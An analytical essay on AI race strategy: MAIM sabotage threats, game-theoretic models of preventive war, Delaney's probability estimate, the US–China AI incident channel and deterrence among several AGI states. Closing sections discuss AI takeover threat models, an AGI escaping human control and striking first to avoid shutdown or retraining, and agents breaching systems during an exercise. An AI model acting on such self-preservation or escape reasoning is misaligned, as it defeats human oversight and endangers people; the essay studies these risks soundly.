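Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is still useful if it steers a determined rival away from the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion.

A threat of sabotage can lead a state to choose a slower method even when it doesn't stop the state from racing. Suppose a recursion would be worth 100 to a state and would bring an attack with 80% probability. A slower method, with people supervising the research, would be worth 60 and would bring an attack with 10% probability. A successful attack would wipe out the project's value, and any attack, successful or not, would do a further 20 of harm. If attacks work 90% of the time, the state can expect a net gain of about 12 from the recursion and 53 from the slower method, so it races using the slower method. If attacks work only 30% of the time, it can expect about 60 from the recursion and 56 from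 the slower method, so it chooses the recursion.

The reply is therefore strong if sabotage is effective. It also depends on rivals being able to tell the two methods apart, which would be difficult without inspections. If both methods were equally likely to provoke an attack, the threat would give the state no reason to prefer the slower one.

The model so far assumes that a state loses nothing by staying out of the race, which few governments believe. If the state expects its rival to win whenever it does not, and would lose 100 if that happened, it has twice as much at stake. The further harm needed to deter it also doubles, from 95 to 190 with weak sabotage and from 35 to 70 with strong sabotage. A threat works much better if the government making it also limits its own AI development. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects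 while racing ahead with its own. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

Fear of losing control has the opposite effect, because it makes winning less attractive. If a state sees a 30% chance that its superintelligence will escape control, and would lose 200 if that happened, the expected value of success falls from 100 to 10. The further harm needed to deter it falls to about 10 with weak sabotage and 4 with strong sabotage. Convincing evidence of this danger could do more to restrain a government than a large improvement in its rivals' ability to attack. But the evidence is unlikely to convince every government equally, and a race can continue if just two remain confident.

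### Does MAIM have a stable outcome?

Some critics argue that MAIM cannot produce stability because it has no Nash equilibrium in which both sides hold back. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual assured destruction has such an equilibrium because a state that attacks will be destroyed. Under MAIM, the critics say, sabotage only delays a project, while the prize for superintelligence may be unlimited, so racing is always better than holding back.

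A game between two states makes the claim easier to judge. Suppose a state that races alone faces an 80% chance of attack, that attacks stop it 90% of the time, and that each attack also does it 50 in other harm. A lone racer then has a 28% chance of gaining 100 but loses 40 on average from attacks, for an expected net loss of 12. A state that holds back while its rival races has a 28% chance of losing 100 to a victorious rival, and loses another 8 on average through the harms and dangers of attacking. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, but each loses 30 on average from the danger of war or loss of control. The table shows the state's expected result.

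| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −36 |
| State races | −12 | −30 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race, because each state does better to match its rival. Both would prefer the first, but neither will hold back without some trust in the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

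The result changes if attacks work only 30% of the time. A lone racer can then expect to gain 36, and a state that holds back while its rival races can expect to lose 84. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, as the critics say. But they are wrong to think that this problem is built into MAIM, because it depends on sabotage being weak.

A threat of sabotage is also harder to believe when the sabotage is unlikely to work. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival won the race. An attack that works 90% of the time averts an expected loss of 90, so it is worth making if the expected loss from a war it might cause is below 90. If the attack works only 30% of the time, that limit falls to 30. The racing state can make the same calculation, so it will take the weaker threat less seriously.

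These figures would not hold if the prize were infinitely valuable, since no finite punishment could outweigh even a tiny chance of winning it. But a state that holds back today may still share in the same prize later, and even a small chance of that would also be infinitely valuable, so the calculation would give no reason to prefer racing to waiting. A very large but finite prize is a more serious worry. If *G* were 1,000 instead of 100, a state would hold back only if it expected ten times as much further harm.

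### Why a weaker state might attack first

A racing state may fear an attack, but a government that is falling behind may also see launching one as its last chance, even if both sides would prefer a peaceful settlement. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this problem in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which Rendall and colleagues cite. War is destructive, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, but they may fail to reach it because one side cannot credibly promise to keep to it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

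Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20 and give each an even chance of taking all of it. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Now suppose one state will soon have superintelligence and could then win with 95% certainty. The weaker state would expect to lose 15 by fighting then, so it would have to accept whatever the stronger one offered, perhaps nothing. Attacking now is worth 30 to it. The stronger state could promise it 40 in future, which would leave both better off than a war today, but nothing would force the stronger state to keep that promise once it had superintelligence.

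The danger depends on how destructive the war would be. If nuclear weapons raise the harm to each side from 20 to 60, the weaker state can expect a net loss of 10 from attacking now. It would do better to wait, even if it ended up with nothing. But if it expects conquest or destruction if it waits, which it values at −50, attacking is again the better choice. A secure second-strike capability would therefore reduce the danger both by making a preventive war more destructive and by giving the weaker state less reason to fear what comes later.

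Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". Fearon's argument supports the weaker conclusion that rational states have reason to fight only if they expect to lose more from a shift in the balance of power than from a war. A country that expects to remain a nuclear power may resent its rival's lead but have no reason to attack.

Effective sabotage could make preventive war less likely, because it gives a frightened government another way to slow its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete. The possibility that sabotage could replace war is one of the better arguments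 for MAIM, though it assumes that the other side would not treat sabotage as an act of war.

The stronger state could also try to make its promises more believable by demonstrating, while its rivals could still resist, that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Delaney suggests that the United States could give its AI a rule that it must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to trust that the rule was really there and that the AI would follow it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but the most important commitment must be made before the leader has its advantage.

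A state with a decisive strategic advantage might still choose not to use it. Delaney distinguishes the ability to prevail over every rival from the ability to do so with negligible losses. For a dominant United States, confronting China could divert resources from its own rapid growth, end profitable trade and leave some American cities at risk from surviving missiles. This gives China a reason to be less afraid, but not a guarantee, because these losses and risks might shrink as the American lead grew.

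### What leaders would have to believe

Two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, set out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

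If that is right, people who advise governments take a risk when they explain how powerful AI might become. Leaders could respond by investing in safety and accepting limits, but they could also decide that they must not let a rival build it first. Delaney lists making China more worried about a race as a sensible policy for anyone who favours MAIM, because a threat of sabotage works only if the government making it cares enough to carry it out. That worry would also make China more willing to go to war.

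Keeping leaders ignorant would be a bad solution, because they could learn about the danger suddenly from their own spies during a crisis. It seems better to tell them early about both the military stakes and the danger of losing control of AI, since leaders who hear only about the military stakes have strong reasons to race or attack.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) discuss three dangers of an AI race: that a rival wins it, that it causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. They give several reasons to doubt that a race would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside.

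They then argue that these reasons might not hold. States have fought preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The risk would be greatest if a rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves in an intelligence explosion. The activity would then no longer look harmless, and leaders would have little time to consider other options.

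Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a covert cyberattack had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its strength, and both sides might go to war believing they had a good chance of winning. A government that has hidden its best cyberweapons in a rival's network cannot use them to deter the rival without revealing them. The sabotage depends on secrecy, which also keeps the rival from knowing the true balance of power.

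A war over AI might also begin as a war over something else, such as Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could already bring the United States and China into conflict. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less far-fetched.

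### American restraint over China's bomb

The United States once considered attacking a rival's nuclear weapons program and decided against it. In July 1963, as China approached its first nuclear test, President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether the Soviet Union would act to prevent the test or would accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

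American officials studied several ways of acting alone against China's nuclear program, including air strikes and sabotage teams from Taiwan. But a State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack at that time. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but would reconsider if the two countries began fighting for other reasons. China tested its first bomb a month later.

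American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong plants.

The case partly supports the sceptics. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so attacking it would have been much less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power today. The United States still held back, partly because it could not find a partner or be sure of success. A government considering an attack on an American or Chinese AI project would face similar doubts and a far more dangerous enemy.

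But American officials believed they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, because their own arsenal was vastly larger and would still deter China. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it could not count on its arsenal for deterrence. The case is therefore good evidence that states tolerate unwelcome shifts in power, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate a threat to their survival. It also fits Delaney's remark about Taiwan, since Johnson's advisers thought a war begun for other reasons might make an attack on China's nuclear plants acceptable.

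### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put rough probabilities on the whole argument for MAIM. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the one considering sabotage. He breaks the argument into three premises:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
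3. If both of these happen, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying the probabilities of Delaney's three premises gives about 25%, which is the chance that China delays AI development by at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes that delay, so its chance is 42%, from multiplying the first two probabilities alone.

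The difference matters because it reveals a dangerous outcome that the single figure hides.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

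On these numbers, if Chinese sabotage works for six months, the United States refuses to back down 40% of the time. Refusal need not mean war, because the United States could move its projects to safer sites and carry on. But the overall chance that an attack on America's leading industry succeeds and the United States then refuses to back down is 17%, which is high enough to make MAIM a risky way to gain time. A failed attack could also provoke a war.

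The estimate also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States holds back because it fears an attack. China would then never need to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney mentions this outcome but does not count it, so 25% may understate the chance that MAIM restrains a race. It may also overstate that chance, because some delays would last little longer than six months before the race resumed.

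Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, although he acknowledges that the third affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid as long as each one takes the earlier premises as given, but the second and third figures would change together. If a convincing US promise to retaliate lowered both to 40%, the chance that China would attack successfully and the United States would back down would fall to about 11%. The chance that China would attack successfully and the United States would refuse to back down would still be 17%, because China would be less likely to attack but the United States would be more likely to resist.

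No data support any of the three probabilities, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result. It would be 15% if each figure were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. The estimate is most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks AI projects can recover quickly would lower the second figure, and someone who expects American leaders to see backing down as weakness would lower the third.

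Even a reliable estimate would not settle whether governments should want MAIM. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would almost certainly end in a loss of control might accept a considerable risk of war to prevent it, while someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem in time would consider the same risk reckless.

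### Resilience instead of threats

Several researchers at RAND would rather reduce the reasons for attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from an attack or a rival's breakthrough) as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make its AI companies and the infrastructure they rely on more resilient. They draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and hope to deter conflict without disrupting American progress in AI.

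The argument for resilience resembles Wohlstetter's case for protected bombers. If attacking data centres would achieve little, a rival has less reason to attack, and a government that expects its projects to survive has less reason to act hastily in a crisis. Resilience also makes accidents less dangerous, because a country that can recover from a power station failure does not have to decide within hours whether an enemy caused it.

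Making AI projects resilient to attack conflicts directly with MAIM. In the model, resilience lowers the chance that an attack will stop a project, and so raises the punishment needed to deter a race. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their AI projects exposed for this reason. Whether states should protect their projects depends on how much damage one state's lead could do. If rivals can protect their nuclear forces and adapt to new weapons, they can safely let each other's projects survive. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, protecting projects on both sides would remove the last way to stop the leader.

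Despite their differences, both approaches depend on rivals believing that the leader will not use its AI to destroy them, and both would benefit from better ways to check what each side is doing. Delaney counts verification research among the few measures that make sense whether or not one supports MAIM.

### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have taken a small step towards communicating about such dangers. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a similar account the next day in *Urgent* (2026) and reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

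There was no clear public sign by late November that the channel had begun to work. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing it as something that the two countries planned to establish, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed AI should never take major military action autonomously. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the term that Trump prefers to AI.)

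The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in using AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

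An accident involving AI agents could be mistaken for sabotage. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, almost 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how the American or Chinese government could assure the other that such a breach of sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. Under a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the victim would have even more reason to suspect sabotage, because both sides would have threatened it.

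A telephone call would not remove that suspicion, because a government that had sent an agent on purpose would also say it had lost control of it. To be convincing, the caller would probably have to share technical records showing what the agent did and what instructions it had received. Those records might reveal how the AI works or where the company's security is weak. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

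The wider relationship leaves limited room for anything more ambitious. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can still catch up. That belief makes China less willing to accept limits, but also gives it less reason to attack.

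## Would deterrence hold once several states have AGI?

If China stays close enough to the United States to catch up, threats and talks may fail to prevent both countries from building AGI, and others may follow. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM to stop any one state from using AI to dominate the rest. Once several states had AGI, deterrence would have to work more like nuclear deterrence, which aims to stop states from using weapons they already have.

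### Herd's argument

An AGI that follows instructions will help with an attack if its operator asks it to. In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd (2024) argued that this could be fatal even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Herd expects AGI projects to build systems that take orders, partly because these are probably easier to build and correct, and partly because the people in charge like power.

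The owners of the first AGI could try to prevent anyone else from building one, which AI safety researchers call a "pivotal act". Herd doubts that they would. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI will be too weak to do this cleanly. It would have to break into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. The owners might also lack the nerve. AGI would therefore spread, and what Herd expects next rests on four premises:

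1. Many people would control AGIs that could improve themselves, and their number would grow.
2. Any of them could prepare an attack in secret, for example with robots that build more robots, underground or even far from Earth.
3. The hidden AGI could quickly invent weapons that nobody else was ready for.
4. Attack would be easier than defence, so whoever attacked first would probably win.

Under these conditions, even an operator with no wish to rule the world might strike because somebody else could. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do. Playing such a game repeatedly often discourages betrayal because players can punish it in the next round, but in Herd's version there may be no next round.

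He asked readers to convince him he was wrong. After the discussion, he concluded that a handful of governments with superintelligence might survive together, "but not indefinitely". He hopes that the first people to control a superhuman AGI will see the danger, enforce a worldwide ban on new ones, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

### Would the first attacker win?

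One reader pointed out a tension in Herd's essay. If the first attack wins, the owners of the first AGI could have used it to stop everyone else, but if stopping everyone else is too hard, a later attacker should fail too. Someone replied in the same discussion that stopping everyone else (a "pivotal act") could be possible but so bloody that the AGI's owners put it off until it became bloodier still. The essay's claims can also be consistent if weapons improve, so that an attack that would fail in the first year of AGI would succeed in the fifth, though defenders would also have had those five years to prepare.

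The attacker's advantage depends partly on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of weapons. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre considers two AIs that fight with drones. He thinks the case for a pre-emptive pivotal act is stronger the more a conflict depends on intelligence rather than material resources. Under Lanchester's square law, a textbook model of battle, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. If better tactics made each drone four times as effective, an opponent could compensate with twice as many drones. The law fits open battles but would not apply to a cyberattack or an engineered disease, where a single success may be enough.

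Another of Herd's readers thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's picture and doubted that other fields favoured the attacker so heavily. James Fearon expects AGI to help the defender in ground warfare. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he points out that an army has to cross open ground to take territory. Better sensors and more firepower would make that crossing more dangerous.

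Fearon also doubts that AGI could turn ideas into weapons very quickly. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and an army then has to make thousands of small decisions before it can use the drones well. Herd's self-replicating robots would remove some of this delay, but they would need time to multiply.

Slow preparation would give rivals more chances to notice it. If they had a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret weapons programme, they would find 92% of programmes that took two years, but only 47% of those that took six months. Herd suggests that a coalition of cooperating AGIs could watch for such programmes everywhere. He hopes that encryption could protect people's privacy under such a system but doesn't know whether it would work. Barnett and Scher argue that a regime of sabotage threats is stable only while AI projects are highly visible and open to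 interference. Mutual surveillance has the same weakness, because a project that needed only a few chips and a buried factory might be hard to detect and disrupt.

A more hopeful reply is that every operator would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a fight for total victory would lead to disaster, each AGI could warn its operator and propose something better. This could prevent wars that begin with a mistake. But if striking first really were an operator's best option, an honest AGI would advise it.

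Herd's second and third premises are the weakest for the first few years, because early AGIs would still depend on large data centres and human-run factories. Both premises become more plausible as robots improve and AGI needs less hardware.

### What would an AI second strike be?

Herd's game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the victims can't retaliate. A secure second-strike capability would remove the advantage of attacking first.

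Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that fear of a shared AI disaster could not replace the threat of retaliation as a deterrent, although some people hope it could. Suppose that a state which rushes to deploy AGI gains 100 if all goes well, but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every state 1,000. If a state is certain its rival will deploy tomorrow, its expected loss is 200 if it waits and 120 if it deploys first. Deploying is better by 80, and the difference would still be 80 if the disaster were ten times worse, because the state faces the same risk of disaster either way. Tan calls the conditions in which states would deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

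Retaliation deters because it comes only if a state attacks. A disaster that may happen whatever the state does gives it no such reason to hold back. But Tan's result depends on each side expecting the other to go ahead. If waiting gave an even chance that the rival would wait too, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 100, and the state should wait. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modeled the choice states face before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

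Among states with AGI, a second-strike capability would have to pass three tests. It must survive an attack, its owner must be able to convince a rival that the capability exists without making it useless, and the damage from retaliation must be certain enough to outweigh what the attacker could gain. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Would it survive? | Could its owner show it without losing it? | Is the damage certain enough? |
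|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Probably, if well hidden or protected | Yes | Yes |
| Dispersed copies of a model | Almost certainly | Mostly | No |
| Hidden computing capacity | Perhaps | Only in part | No |
| Access to a rival's networks | Until the rival finds it | No | No |
| Automated retaliation | Only if its weapons and sensors do | Its existence, but not its software | Depends on the weapons |

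Only nuclear forces pass all three tests.

### Nuclear forces

A government can parade its missiles and announce that submarines are on patrol without revealing where they are. Whether enough of them would survive an attack depends on how far ahead the state with better AI is, but Fearon thinks a threatened government would have many ways to adapt. A general could choose targets and routes by tossing coins in private, and no AGI could predict the result without detailed information about the toss. Fearon also relays a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

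If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could hide nuclear weapons in the ocean, in remote orbits or inside its rival's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could perhaps wait on the seabed. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a small bomb could not be smuggled the same way.

Smuggled bombs would be a poor basis for a stable peace, however. Their owner could not prove they existed without prompting rivals to search for them, and a rival that found one would probably conclude an attack had begun. They would also be harder to guard against theft than missiles kept at home.

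Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe an even more desperate option. A weaker state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it at once. If this caused a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate, it would harm the enemy without any warhead having to get past a missile shield. Such severe cooling is doubtful, because studies mostly attribute nuclear winter to smoke from burning cities, and a remote detonation would produce much less smoke. It would also poison the state's own territory first.

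Fearon accepts that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of officers or leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. He dislikes debates in which one side can give AGI any power it likes, because no policy could be defended in them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They are right about the logic, but a government would still need positive reasons to trust an untested method before striking first.

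### Copies, computers and hidden access

The weights of even a very large model fit on a few portable drives, so a state could keep copies in embassies, bunkers and submarines. A rival that had seen the model at work would have no reason to doubt that copies existed. But to retaliate with a copy, the state would need chips to run it and either weapons or a way into the attacker's computers. A threat to recover in a year and take revenge is much weaker than a threat to destroy cities within hours. Dispersed copies are more useful for denial than for retaliation, since they make it hard for an attacker to eliminate a rival's AI for good.

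Hidden computers would allow a faster response but are harder to conceal, because 100,000 advanced chips need more than 100 megawatts of electricity and give off almost all of it as heat. Small groups of chips in ordinary commercial buildings would be less conspicuous. Their owner could prove it had them by switching off its known data centres and then solving an agreed problem that needed a great deal of computing, but the electricity use and network traffic during the demonstration might reveal where they were. Even if the chips survived an attack, a retaliatory cyberattack would have to get through defences that the attacker's AGI had just prepared.

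If a state has already planted malicious code in a rival's networks, the rival can't destroy the code by bombing that state, because the code sits on the rival's own computers. Someone must still activate it, unless it acts automatically when a regular signal stops, in which case a broken cable could start a war. But as with any hidden cyberweapon, the state loses its access once it reveals it. A state with ten ways in could give up one as a demonstration, but the rival would then look for others like it, and neither side would know how many of the remaining nine still worked.

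This ignorance may discourage attacks. Fearon notes that commanders who suspect a rival has penetrated their systems cannot be sure that a complex operation will go as planned. If both sides have this worry, he thinks it could make peace slightly more likely. The effect would disappear if one side's AGI could find all the intruders in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems.

### Automated retaliation

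A system like the Soviet Perimeter allows a state to retaliate even if none of its leaders survive, but some of its weapons still have to survive. Goldstein and Salib mention a version that would launch unless its operators sent a coded message at regular intervals.

Such a system could launch by accident if the message failed to arrive for some harmless reason. If operators must send it daily and each message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing this way, the chance of an accidental launch over ten years is about 3.6%. Longer deadlines and repeated attempts would lower the risk but also give an attacker more time to find and disable the system. The attacker might steal the code and send the message itself after destroying the government. Because a rival can't inspect the software, the owner would find it hard to prove that the system would ignore a forged message or a false alarm.

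### Nuclear states without leading AI

A nuclear arsenal does not depend on advanced AI, so a country could fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. The United States has thousands more warheads and a much larger economy, but it still cannot safely invade.

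Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, he compares it to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Russia could therefore expect to keep its independence against an AGI-armed rival if enough of its weapons would survive.

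A nuclear arsenal is much less useful when the stakes are lower. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib infer that a state with AGI could win proxy wars, in which it and a nuclear rival back opposing sides, while avoiding the rival's territory. They think this might greatly increase warfare without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. Their view of the nuclear risk seems too hopeful for a country in Russia's position. If it kept losing conventional conflicts near its borders, it would have almost nothing left to bargain with except nuclear threats, and it would be tempted to make them over smaller issues.

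If Fearon is right, coming second in AI is also much less bad than many models of the race assume. Tan assumes the second state would get almost none of the prize because the winner would end its sovereignty. Tan also finds that giving the loser a large enough share would eliminate the suicide region. A secure arsenal could have some of the same effect by limiting what the winner can take.

### Attacks that nobody claims

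Retaliation against the wrong state punishes an innocent country and leaves the attacker free to try again. A large missile launch is easy to trace, but an engineered disease might look natural, and a cyberattack can pass through computers in many countries. AGI could also plant evidence pointing to someone else.

The more states that could have carried out an attack, the stronger the evidence needed to identify the attacker. Suppose investigators find a clue that is ten times as likely if one particular state is guilty as if any other suspect is. If there are two suspects, both equally likely before the clue was found, the chance that this state is guilty is 91%. With eight such suspects, it is only 59%. A government might order sanctions at that level of confidence, but few would risk a nuclear war. If every suspect could have planted the clue to frame that state, investigators would learn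 very little from it. AGI would also help investigators find hidden traces, but the same skill can be used to remove or fake them, so its overall effect on attribution is hard to guess.

Anonymity helps little if a state wants to rule, because it must eventually give orders to the countries it has defeated. The survivors would then know whom to blame, and any remaining nuclear forces would have a target. An anonymous attack makes more sense for a state that wants to weaken its rivals slowly, or for a third party that wants two others to fight. Vaccines, spare equipment and well-protected networks deter such attacks better than threats do, because they work no matter who the attacker is.

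### More states, more wars?

If each pair of states with AGI has an independent 1% chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year is 1 − 0.99ᵖ, where *p* is the number of pairs. Among *n* states, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The last column covers a different case, in which one state attacks all the others at once and has a 90% chance of preventing each from retaliating.

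| States with AGI | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in a year | Chance that an attacker escapes all retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 66% |
| 9 | 36 | 30% | 43% |

The risks are unlikely to be independent. A war over Taiwan could draw in several allies, so many pairs of states might go to war at the same time or not at all. In the extreme case, where every war has the same cause, nine states would face only a 1% chance of war each year, but any war would involve all nine. At the other extreme, where no two pairs ever fight in the same year, the annual chance of war would be 36%.

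Many pairs also have little to fight about, as Britain and France do today. Nine states have had nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test in 2006. If each pair had run an independent 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for the following 20 years would have been less than 0.1%. Unless the world has been extremely lucky, the average risk per pair has been well below 1%. AGI could raise that risk, but the 30% figure is not a forecast.

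The table's last column gives the best reason to think that having more states with AGI could strengthen deterrence. A state that attacked one rival would alarm all the rest, and one of Herd's readers argued that a larger group of nuclear states had meant a larger natural alliance of "everyone else" against an aggressor. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay comparing a world with one superintelligence to a world with many, makes the related point that coalitions often give smaller states some influence. But such an alliance might not form, because each state may prefer to let the others take the risk of resisting, and an attacker could promise to spare those who stayed out.

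Additional AGI operators strengthen deterrence only if they can resist a bid for dominance. Nine governments with secure arsenals would be a serious obstacle to one, but a hundred companies and private groups with AGI might not be. More operators would also make an attempt more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of attempting a takeover in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 9% with nine operators and 63% with a hundred. Herd's argument is therefore much stronger against the uncontrolled spread of AGI than against a small group of states having it.

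The move from one AGI power to two could be especially dangerous. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, notes that a preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage. It would have only one new rival to disarm, and that rival's system might not yet be ready.

Even a constant 1% yearly risk of war gives a 63% chance of war within a century. Rendall and colleagues consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, which agrees with Herd's "not indefinitely". But that conclusion assumes the yearly risk does not keep falling. If it began at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total chance of war over all future years would be just under 10%. A standoff among AGI powers could therefore be worth having for a few decades if governments used the time to make it safer.

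### Whom a threat can move

Threats can deter a state whose AGI obeys orders, because the people giving the orders have cities, families and careers to lose and can tell the system to stop. This works only if they have time to act. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Perry World House, warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that they do great harm before people can intervene. He adds that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating in the way people are. A government that lets AI decide whether to escalate may therefore be harder for its rivals to deter, even if the AI follows instructions perfectly.

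If an AGI escaped human control, threatening its former owners would not deter it unless it valued them. To deter the system, people would need to know what it wanted, be able to destroy something it valued, and convince it that they would do so. This could be difficult if it had copies in many countries and did not care whether any city was destroyed.

Deterrence also needs a believable promise to spare an opponent that complies. People would find it hard to make that promise to an escaped AI system, which could expect them to shut it down or retrain it as soon as they had the chance. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between humans and AI, in which each side fears the other's next move and has reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. The danger would be greatest before the system became superintelligent, when people could still hope to stop it.

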